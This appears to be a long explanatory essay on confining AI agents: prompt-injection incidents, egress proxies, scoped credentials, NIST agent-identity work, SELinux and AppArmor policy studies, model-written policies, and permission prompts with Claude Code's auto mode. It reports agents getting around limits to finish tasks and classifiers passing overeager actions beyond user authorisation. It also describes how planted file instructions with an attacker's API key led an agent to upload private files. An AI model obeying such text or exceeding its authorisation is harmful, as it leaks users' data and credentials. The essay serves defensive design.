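The harmful prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise led Claude Code to send out an employee's cloud credentials almost every time. Stealing a credential can do more lasting damage than misusing it during one session, because a thief can generally use the copy from another computer until it expires or somebody revokes it.

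The prompt was also easy to copy. Anthropic staff posted it in the company's Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

*Egress control*, which limits where a confined program may send data, would have stopped the transfer if the outside address was not on the list of permitted destinations. But a second incident, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, showed that such a list is not enough. Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so its list had to include the API. The API also accepts file uploads. Someone placed a malicious file in the user's shared folder, with hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder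 to that account. The proxy that enforced the list allowed the upload because the API was a permitted destination.

This is essentially Boebert's attack, with an API key as the capability. An outsider left the key in a file, and an agent with access to private data read the key and used it to send the data out. Hardy's rule would not have helped, because the request did carry the authority it used. Taking away all the user's own credentials would not have helped either, because the key belonged to the attacker.

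Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list of permitted domains as a grant of every function that a program can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. If the assistant is allowed to contact a code-hosting site to push a change, it may also be able to post a comment there or upload the project to a stranger's account. The site's owner can also add functions later, which would expand the grant without anyone editing the list.

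Anthropic closed the gap with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch data itself. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

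Binding requests to the session's token is a good fix for this service, because Anthropic issues the tokens and can recognize a legitimate request. Every other domain on the list would need its own check. The proxy's position may also be a weakness, because code that took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to bypass it.

Ordinary domain lists are still useful, but they need care. In Codex's standard sandbox mode, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless a network proxy is also on. With the proxy on, commands cannot reach any outside host until the user allows one, and deny rules override allow rules. The proxy also blocks private addresses by default, so a command cannot use an innocent-looking host name to reach another machine on the user's network. OpenAI warns that a hostile host name might still resolve to a different address after the check, and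 recommends a further control at a lower layer where that is a concern. These rules only match destinations, so they would not have stopped the upload in the Cowork incident if the API's domain was on the list.

### Secrets that a proxy adds

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Claude Cowork already leaves the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, and a code push could work on the same principle:

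1. The assistant runs Git in the sandbox. Git has no credential and can reach only the proxy.
2. The proxy, outside the sandbox, checks that the request is a push to the project's repository.
3. It adds the credential and forwards the request to the code server.
4. The server accepts the push, and the proxy returns the reply without the credential.

Because the proxy holds the key, hostile text cannot make the assistant leak it, and the assistant's access ends when the proxy stops. While the proxy is running, the assistant can still misuse the key through it. A bad line in the build script would reach the server under the user's name. If the proxy checks only the host and not the repository or the operation, the assistant could also delete branches or alter other projects.

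Such a proxy repeats the mistake of Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own authority on whatever a less trusted program names. Alan Karp, writing on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, describes the same problem in online services. A service that reads and writes files for its users often presents only its own credential, so it needs access to every file that any user might name. A user can then name the service's billing file as the output file. To avoid this problem in the proxy, the user or an administrator should choose which repository it can use when the session starts, and the proxy should hold a credential for that repository alone.

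The proxy should also be out of the agent's reach. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which has access to live cloud systems, already had narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes. After a year in production, its developers considered those restrictions insufficient on their own, according to *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* by the Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026). They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and can bypass any control inside an environment it can influence.

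Project Navi proposes separate containers for the untrusted coding agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged program that carries out approved actions. The SELinux policy's push program, the only program that could read the SSH key, was a simpler broker of this kind.

### Secrets removed before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex has a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, ordinary scripts can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install private packages. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

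An assistant in this environment could edit the build script and run the tests, but it would have no key to push the change and, by default, no connection to the code server. The user or a separate service would have to push the finished change. Hostile text could not cause a theft or an unwanted push during the agent phase, but it could still lead the assistant to add a bad line to the script. If whoever pushed the change didn't notice that line, it would reach everyone else on the project.

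Removing the secrets also works only if setup leaves no copies behind. *Back to the Future* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A hijacked assistant could also add a malicious package to the project's list, and if the next setup installs whatever is listed, that package would run with access to the secrets.

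The design suits a job with a clear beginning and end, such as fixing a build error, but is poorly suited to the assistant's other work of reading and sending mail, which requires access to the mailbox throughout. Even a coding agent may still hold one credential that an attacker could steal, the one it uses to access its own model. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything inside that container, including Codex's credentials.

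### Short-lived, narrow tokens

When the assistant has to hold a credential, the possible damage depends on what the credential permits and how long it lasts. NIST warns against giving agents permanent API keys, which usually give access to a whole service. They are also *bearer* credentials, so anyone with a copy can use them. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a service issue a token for only some of a user's rights. The token can expire after a few minutes and name the one service that should accept it.

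When the assistant needs to push code, the harness could request a token that permits writing to one repository for ten minutes. Anyone who stole the token could write only to that repository and only during those ten minutes, though that is enough time to push a malicious change. The user's SSH key, by contrast, works on every server that accepts it until someone revokes the key.

A token also cannot be narrower than the permissions the server recognises. If the server has a single "write" permission, a token issued for updating one branch may also allow the assistant to delete another. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request narrower permissions, but the server has to support it.

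*Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession* (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, and the program must prove with each request that it has that key. A copied token, such as one leaked through a log, is therefore useless on its own. DPoP does little against a hijacked assistant that can use both the token and the key, because the assistant can send the harmful request itself.

Deciding what each token should permit is harder. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. An assistant investigating a build error may find that the fault is in another repository. It then needs a new token, and whoever issues the token must decide whether the task or a hostile web page led to the request.

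### A separate identity for the agent

With the other designs, the code server may still treat the agent's requests as the user's. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. Claude Cowork partly meets this recommendation by giving each session a token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

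Suppose the assistant has an account on the code server:

1. The assistant connects with its own key.
2. The server finds that this account may create branches in one repository but may not change the main version.
3. It accepts the assistant's new branch, and records which agent pushed it and for whom.
4. Someone else reviews the branch and merges it.

The server now enforces the limit, so it holds even if the assistant escapes from its sandbox or someone steals its key. A separate account also lets the server enforce Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. If the assistant used the user's account, the server could not distinguish the user's approval of a change from the assistant's.

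A reviewer can still miss a bad line, and the damage may begin before the review. Many code servers automatically build each new branch, so the altered script could run there with whatever secrets the build has. A separate identity also doesn't stop the assistant from reading files on the laptop and sending them elsewhere.

An agent that serves a whole team recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem. If its single account has everybody's rights, one colleague can ask it for a document that only another may read. Its rights should therefore depend on whose request it is handling. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two.

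Some companies already sell controls of this kind. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, for example, combines the OpenShell sandbox with optional hardware monitoring to control agents' identity, authority and access (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

### NIST's work on agent identity

In a paper NIST released in February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence would build an example from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Next Generation Access Control, also a candidate, represents users, objects and policies as one graph and can update its rules in response to events. Booth and colleagues also want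 to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that policies can take their origin into account, much as they can with integrity labels.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. One, described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, pointed out that websites' bot detection is mostly meant to block automation and cannot confirm that a real person has authorised an agent. The response called for standards that cryptographically tie the agent to that person.

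In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). In October, Booth and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on agents. A demonstration was still being planned when Galluzzo was due to speak about it on November 10.

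The project will begin with agents inside companies, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use, and may later cover agents that belong to individuals. NIST has already criticised the arrangement in the running example, where an agent runs on a laptop with its user's account and credentials, because the agent can impersonate the user and has overly broad access. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally, and recommends a hardened harness and possibly a sandbox.

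## Writing and maintaining the policy

Sandboxes, proxies and agent accounts all enforce rules that somebody has to write and maintain. The SELinux policy for the assistant had twelve central rules, and a working version would need many more. Researchers measured how hard this work is for ordinary software long before anyone tried to confine agents.

### Checking a policy of 50,000 statements

A type enforcement policy can fit almost any program, while Biba's rules are too strict for most software. However, it is hard to tell what thousands of separate type enforcement permissions together allow, whereas Biba's guarantees are easy to state. SELinux's developers published an example policy as a starting point for administrators. They had refined it by running programs, checking what SELinux refused and adjusting the rules. *Humpty Dumpty*, a 2004 message on a Red Hat mailing list, compares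 SELinux's policy language to assembly language, the low-level code that programmers rarely write by hand.

Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, asked whether that policy protected the programs on which the security of the whole system depends, known as the *trusted computing base*. The policy had over 50,000 statements, which assigned permissions to over 700 process types and groups of types. The three IBM researchers built an analysis tool called Gokyo and worked in rounds:

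1. They started with 12 process types that they considered trusted, including those of the kernel and the login program.
2. Gokyo listed the violations of Biba's rules, where a trusted program could read something that an untrusted program could write.
3. For each conflict, they chose a remedy. They could trust the other program as well, remove it from the system, make the trusted program check its input, or change the permissions or labels.
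4. They updated the lists and ran Gokyo again. After five rounds, every conflict had a proposed remedy.

The first round produced 26 groups of conflicts. In one, a program that cleans up temporary files could write to files that the package manager reads. Jaeger and colleagues removed the cleaning program.

Gokyo also suggested a remedy for each group, but the researchers chose a different one in 12 of the 26 cases. Kalkowski's (2008) slides, which have the same title as the paper, describe this as 46% "wrong classifications". The tool was good at finding conflicts, but people still had to know what each program was for.

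By the end, the trusted base had grown from 12 types to 30, and 25 others had to be removed, including those for sending mail, printing, file sharing and the graphical login screen. The assistant's laptop needs these, though a web server doesn't. Trusted programs still had permission to open every file, and making them check everything they received from the network would take much more work. Jaeger and colleagues had a promising list of repairs, but they did not yet have a policy that protected the trusted base.

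They did not think a simpler model would help, because it would break applications and people would then get around the rules. Policies have stayed large since. HEP Journals' *Policy as Code* (2026), which announces a new analysis method, reports that modern SELinux policies often have tens of thousands of rules and that existing tools check only some of their properties.

### How Android's policy grew

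Android should be an easier case, because its policy started small and Google maintains the main part of it.

Im, Chen and Wallach (2018), in *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, followed the policy through about 16,100 recorded changes. Policy authors use shorthand for groups of domains, types and permissions, which the researchers expanded into basic units they called boxes and then counted. Counting lines would have been misleading, because a single line that gives three domains four permissions on five types stands for 60 separate permissions. Measured in boxes, the policy's complexity grew exponentially.

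Some of that growth made phones safer. Android's developers initially put many system services in an "unconfined" domain that SELinux barely restricted, and each service they moved out needed its own rules. Im and colleagues also link policy changes to security problems such as Stagefright, a group of flaws in Android's media software. But even if every addition improves the policy, the policy as a whole can become too complicated for anyone to understand.

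Once Android 5.0 required every process to run in a confined domain, phone makers had to write SELinux rules for their own components. Many had little experience with SELinux, and different makers made the same kinds of mistakes in their policies.

### What happened when users wrote the rules

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, asked 39 people to confine two programs on Linux. One was the Opera web browser. The other was a Tetris game that the researchers had altered to behave like a Trojan horse. The participants were mainly IT students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Each used three systems in random order, after watching a video about each one:

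- **SELinux**, with the standard tools in Fedora Linux
- **AppArmor**, which lists the files each program may use by path instead of by label
- **FBAC-LSM**, the researchers' own system, in which the user picks a description such as "Web Browser" or "Game" and fills in a few details, such as the download folder

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
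| Participants who put a policy for Opera into force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Participants whose policy was in force and let Opera run | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Average time for both programs | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

Some participants wrote a policy but never switched it on, probably without realising. SELinux only logs violations of a new policy until the user edits a file to have it enforced. Seven SELinux test machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules participants had written.

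Schreuders and colleagues were testing their own system against its competitors, although they did not tell participants it was theirs. SELinux was also at a disadvantage with the game, because Fedora's built-in rules for the game stopped 22 participants from creating their own and gave no protection against any of the threats in the test. Still, the gap for Opera is too large for these problems to explain. It supports Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, because describing a program as a web browser is closer to how users think than listing file types.

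"This is a coding assistant" would be a much less useful description. A policy based on it would have to cover every compiler, test tool and package manager a project might need, which is nearly everything the user can run.

### Learning from refused accesses

The usual shortcut is to base the policy on the program's observed behavior. The administrator runs the program in a mode that records violations without blocking them, then turns the record into rules. On SELinux, `audit2allow` reads the log and prints the rules that would have permitted each refused access. Im and colleagues describe the same habit among Android developers. AppArmor has a *learning mode*, in which the user reviews each recorded access and chooses whether to allow it in future.

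Learning a policy from a program's recorded behavior works well if the program behaves properly during the recording. In Schreuders and colleagues' study, AppArmor policies for Opera were slightly tighter than those from FBAC-LSM, but many of the AppArmor policies stopped the browser from working. A learned policy also permits whatever the program did, including its mistakes and attacks.

The Tetris game showed how badly this can go. The researchers had deliberately loosened the test machines' ordinary file permissions, so the learned policy was often the only protection left. Of the participants who put an AppArmor policy into force:

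- 74% let the game open the file of encrypted passwords
- 71% let it change the file that matches host names to network addresses, which could redirect the user's traffic
- 68% gave it unrestricted network access
- 47% let it start automatically at login

Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why AppArmor took the least time. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious. FBAC-LSM did better because its users described what a game should do before it had done anything. On average, its policies left 6 sensitive resources open to the game, compared with 14.5 under AppArmor.

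The behavior of legitimate programs can be just as hard to explain. *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, a 2007 message on the Linux kernel mailing list, discusses the Thunderbird mail program, which requested the right to change its user ID. Learning mode could record the request but not the reason for it. The message attributes the difficulty to the complexity of the underlying system, whether rules use path names or labels.

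EASEAndroid, a research system from 2015, tried to separate good accesses from bad ones. It started with access patterns that analysts had already classified and used machine learning to classify new ones in logs from phones in use. This is much better than allowing everything, but it depends on many phones running the same software, so that normal behaviour forms a pattern.

An agent has no such pattern. Suppose the administrator records what the assistant does for a week. On Monday it downloads packages, on Tuesday it answers mail, and on Wednesday it pushes code. The learned policy permits all three at any time, so a hostile email the following Tuesday can exploit the rights to download packages and push code. When the user asks for something new, the policy blocks it and the administrator adds a rule. As this repeats, the policy approaches everything the login permits.

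Generating policy rules from logged denials can permit an attack that SELinux blocked. When the tampered build script tried to open the SSH key, SELinux refused and logged the attempt. If the administrator runs `audit2allow` on that log, one of the suggested rules would let the editing agent read the key. The `neverallow` assertion in the assistant's policy would block this rule, but only because the policy's author had thought to protect the SSH key.

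### Conseca: a policy from trusted context

If an agent's needs change with each request, its policy could change too. An administrator can't write a new policy every few minutes, so several research systems have a language model write it and ordinary code enforce it. In SEAgent, by contrast, an administrator labels the tools by hand.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents Conseca, which uses a model to write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the names of the user's folders, but not emails or web pages. Conseca then checks every action the agent proposes against the policy and gives the agent the reason for each decision.

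When the user asks the assistant to fix the build error, Conseca might permit changes to the project and forbid sending mail. A hostile web page could not alter that policy, because the model that wrote it never read the page. But the developer has to be careful about what counts as trusted, including folder names. If the user has downloaded a stranger's project, the stranger chose some of those names.

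*Contextual Agent Security* acknowledges that the policy can be only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires, and that the model cannot predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email says, the request doesn't show which tools the agent will need. The developer could have the system ask the user, which takes effort, or clean up tool results before passing them on, which may let something hostile through.

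### Progent: rules that can shrink freely

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model that writes the policy read tool results, but limits what the model can do with them. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might permit posting to Slack, but only to a user called alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.

A model writes the first policy, P₁, from the user's request, and proposes a new version after each tool result. Before adopting it, Progent asks an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to compare the two. In effect, the question is whether there is any tool call c such that

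Pᵢ₊₁ permits c, and Pᵢ does not.

Progent automatically applies a policy update that only removes permissions, but an update that permits anything new is an expansion and needs approval. A safe comparison of the old and new policies must also treat an update that removes one right and adds another as an expansion, since it still permits something new.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

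| What the agent reads | Proposed change to the policy | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Permit reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
| The user's Slack name, alice | Permit posting only to alice | Applies the change |
| Recent emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider | None, or permit sending email if the message fools the model | Asks for approval of any new right |

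Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of permitted actions cannot grow without approval. It resembles Biba's low-water mark, where a program's integrity level could only fall. But Progent can expand permissions with approval, so the agent does not have to restart when it needs another tool.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

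The low attack rates show that OpenAI's GPT-4o seldom proposed harmful permissions, but they do not measure the guarantee itself. The tests used an approver that accepted every expansion, so Progent granted any permission that a hostile email fooled the model into adding. An approver that refused every expansion would make the guarantee much stronger, but the agent could never have posted the summary to Slack. With a person as approver, both security and usefulness depend on that person distinguishing the first row of the table from the last, and in both rows the request for more rights comes from an email.

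The guarantee also starts from P₁. If the first policy is too broad, the agent can do harm without ever needing an expansion.

### Can a model write the rules that bind it?

Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to using one language model to protect another, because both may have the same weaknesses. They particularly criticize Conseca, which checks actions only one at a time. The model that plans the agent's actions reads hostile text and may be able to guess what the policy permits. It could then split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

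ControlValve, another system that Villa and colleagues examine, partly addresses this by checking the order of actions. Before the task starts, a model draws a graph of permitted sequences and writes plain-language rules for each step. Ordinary code checks each action against the graph, and a model then judges whether the action follows the rules. This catches a step taken out of order, but if the graph permits too many sequences, the gap remains for the whole task.

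The systems differ mainly in what the writer of the rules may read:

| | What the model reads before it writes rules | What checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Ordinary code |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | Ordinary code, with a solver and an approver for changes |
| ControlValve | Trusted information | Ordinary code, then a model |

Models vary widely in how well they resist hostile text. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two kinds of agent, with 500 attacks on each model. When the agent chose one action at a time, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they were better at following complex instructions. Newer models can be far more resistant, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on Gray Swan's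 benchmark, but persistent attackers still sometimes get through.

The same study offers some support for writing rules early. Attacks were generally less successful when the agent made a plan before it started, except with DeepSeek-V3. A plan made before the agent reads anything hostile gives it something to compare later instructions with. A policy written at that point gives stronger protection because the agent cannot simply abandon it.

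Even without hostile text from an attacker, a model that writes its own policy may make the rules permissive so that it can finish its task. Anthropic has seen its models get around limits to complete a task. Having a different model write the policy would help, as long as that model isn't judged by how often the working model succeeds.

A model seems most useful here for removing permissions. A solver can verify that a new policy is narrower than the old one, whoever wrote it, so a mistake inconveniences the user but rarely weakens security. There is no equivalent check that the user would have wanted a new permission. If an administrator had already set an outer limit, a solver could also compare the first policy against it. Progent's general rules, which apply to every task, could serve as that limit.

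### Completeness and robustness

Villa and colleagues also wanted a way to compare such systems. They borrowed their method from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game that an attacker tries to win.

A test, φ, takes a prompt, its context and the system's result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. No program can compute φ, because people disagree about what is useful or harmful, but φ makes it possible to define two separate properties.

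*Completeness* describes how the system performs when nobody attacks it. A system is p-complete if φ = 1 with probability at least p, for any efficient method of choosing the prompt and context. *Robustness* describes what an attacker can change. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may see the model, tamper with its training data or insert text into its context. Trivial wins don't count, such as training a model to believe that elephants fly and then asking it about elephants. The attacker's advantage is

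Adv = Pr[φ = 0 under attack] − (1 − p)

If the assistant normally fails on 10% of requests and an attacker can make it fail 25% of the time, the advantage is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

An assistant that refuses every request has p = 0 and fails with probability 1 whether or not anyone attacks it. The attacker's advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the assistant counts as perfectly robust. A figure for blocked attacks therefore means little without one for completed work.

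Villa and colleagues prove a direct conflict only for the secrecy of training data. They argue that a system cannot learn to tell cats from dogs if it may not reveal anything about any single training example. They suggest identifying which data is confidential and making its protection one of the conditions in φ. For the assistant, someone would still have to decide which files are confidential.

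They also prove that a system can combine a "creative" component, which proposes a program for the agent to run, with a "boring" one, which accepts or rejects it. If each component is complete and robust for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and robust for φ. The creative component must write code with enough structure and documentation for the boring one to check.

The proof doesn't explain how to build a boring component that good. Villa and colleagues suspect it may have to be about as complex as the component it checks. That would make it hard to use as a reference monitor, which Anderson said must be small enough to verify. Progent's solver avoids the problem because it only checks whether a policy has grown, which is easier than determining whether the growth is harmful.

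### Settings that users cannot loosen

Companies already set outer limits for agents in a much simpler way. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration that its own staff use. Some settings are in a requirements file, which administrators control and users cannot override:

| Requirement | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes | Staff cannot switch the sandbox off for a whole session | Reading most of the machine |
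| Web searches only from OpenAI's cache | The search tool does not contact websites directly | Hostile text in a cached page |
| A network proxy with permitted and blocked domains | Codex needs approval for unfamiliar domains | Whatever the permitted domains allow, and programs on the same machine |

OpenAI distributes these requirements through its cloud service, Apple's system for managing company Macs, or local files. It can test different versions on different teams, so one group doesn't need another's rights.

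If the assistant ran under this configuration, the administrator's limits and the policy for the task would both apply:

permitted actions = administrator's limits ∩ task policy

A mistake in the task policy could then never grant more access than the administrator allows. Boebert and Kain combined their type table with the other access rules in the same way.

The outer limits are still wide. OpenAI's ordinary configuration file makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so engineers don't have to add each project separately. An agent working on one project can therefore damage the others. The list of permitted domains includes everything under `openai.com`. A company that copies this list should check whether any permitted service accepts uploads to a stranger's account, as Anthropic's API did in the Cowork incident.

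OpenAI also has rules that let common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One covers listing and viewing proposed code changes on GitHub. Another lets Codex inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, with the commands `get`, `describe` and `logs`. These commands don't change anything, but `get` can retrieve stored passwords if the user's account has access to them.

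Each published rule has a justification next to it, such as "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI," so later maintainers can see why the rule exists and whether it is still needed. A rule generated by `audit2allow` shows only that a program once tried to gain access.

OpenAI also learns from refusals, but it has better records. Codex can log the user's request, the approval decisions, the tools' results and the connections the proxy refused, so a security team can see what the agent was trying to do when the sandbox blocked it. An AI agent sorts the alerts first, and people review its analysis. OpenAI uses the same logs to find out how often the network sandbox blocks or interrupts its staff and where the settings need adjusting. Someone still has to decide whether a frequent refusal justifies changing the rule.

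## Permission prompts and approval fatigue

When a rule blocks legitimate work, the system can ask the user for permission instead of waiting for somebody to change the policy. This is quick, and the user often knows better than the administrator whether an action fits the task. But letting the user waive a mandatory control makes it discretionary, so its protection depends on how carefully the user reads each prompt.

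### User Account Control in Windows

Before Vista, most people used Windows from an administrator account, so every program they started could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which ran those programs with only ordinary rights, at the medium integrity level. When a program needed administrator rights, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user for approval. Approved programs ran at the high integrity level. Microsoft also hoped the prompts would push software makers to stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need.

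In a 2008 post on its Windows 7 engineering blog, Microsoft reported that the share of Vista sessions with a permission prompt had fallen from about half at first to about a third a year later. Users approved roughly 90% of the prompts. Windows 7 still prompted for other companies' programs, but by default it no longer prompted when users changed Windows settings, and it let many of Microsoft's own components gain administrator rights silently. Researchers soon showed that a malicious program could use one of those components as a confused deputy.

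Microsoft did not consider such a bypass a security flaw. Its engineer Mark Russinovich had explained in 2007 that UAC prompts were not a security boundary, because programs with and without administrator rights run in the same user's account and share files and settings through which one can influence the other.

UAC would do almost nothing to restrain the assistant. The user's ordinary rights cover reading the SSH key, deleting the mail archive and emailing the tax records, so Windows would not prompt for any of them.

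### Android's permission screens

Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions before the user installed an app, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied this design in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In each, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

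In 2015, Android 6.0 moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment an app first needs them. Someone who has just pressed a camera button can see why the app needs the camera. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends that apps use a resource after a related user action wherever possible, and get separate authorisation for background use.

An agent does nearly all its work in the background, and may open files and run commands for twenty minutes after a single request. A permission prompt during that work appears when the agent tries to use a resource, but nothing the user has just done explains it.

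### How people answer an agent's prompts

Claude Code originally let its model read files freely but asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an approval rate that high does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do push back when asked about the whole task. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session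 and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, but that alone does not explain why the refusal rate fell later in the session.

People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* One group of 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts were few and in plain language, and a large share of them should have been refused.

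Another group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions reached them as prompts. When prompted about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group without rules. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that the rules had already filtered out the worst requests.

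Developers know that they do not always read permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Almost all were more comfortable with read-only access. That is sensible for source code but not for SSH keys, because reading a key is enough to steal it.

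Many users avoid the prompts. By mid-2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Others had written a rule that allows every Python command, which permits nearly everything because a Python script can start any other program.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts without relying on the user's answers to them. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, prompts fell by 84% because most commands run inside the sandbox no longer needed approval.

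Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Stepping in is a reasonable way to stop a bad approach to a bug, but it comes too late for an email that the assistant has already sent. Anthropic adds that trouble becomes harder to notice as commands grow more complicated and several agents work at once.

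### Auto mode

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model, called the classifier, approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions it checks:

- File reads, searches and other actions that change nothing run without a check, as do actions that the user's narrower permission rules allow.
- Edits inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
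- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The agent could therefore add a bad line to the build script unchecked, but the classifier would check the command that runs the build. The classifier reads the user's messages and all the agent's tool calls, so its input would also include the edit. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

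The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and allows most of them. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through more *overeager* actions, in which Claude tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The share of these that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

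When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

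Anthropic's newer figures are better. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it would have allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have added very little. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

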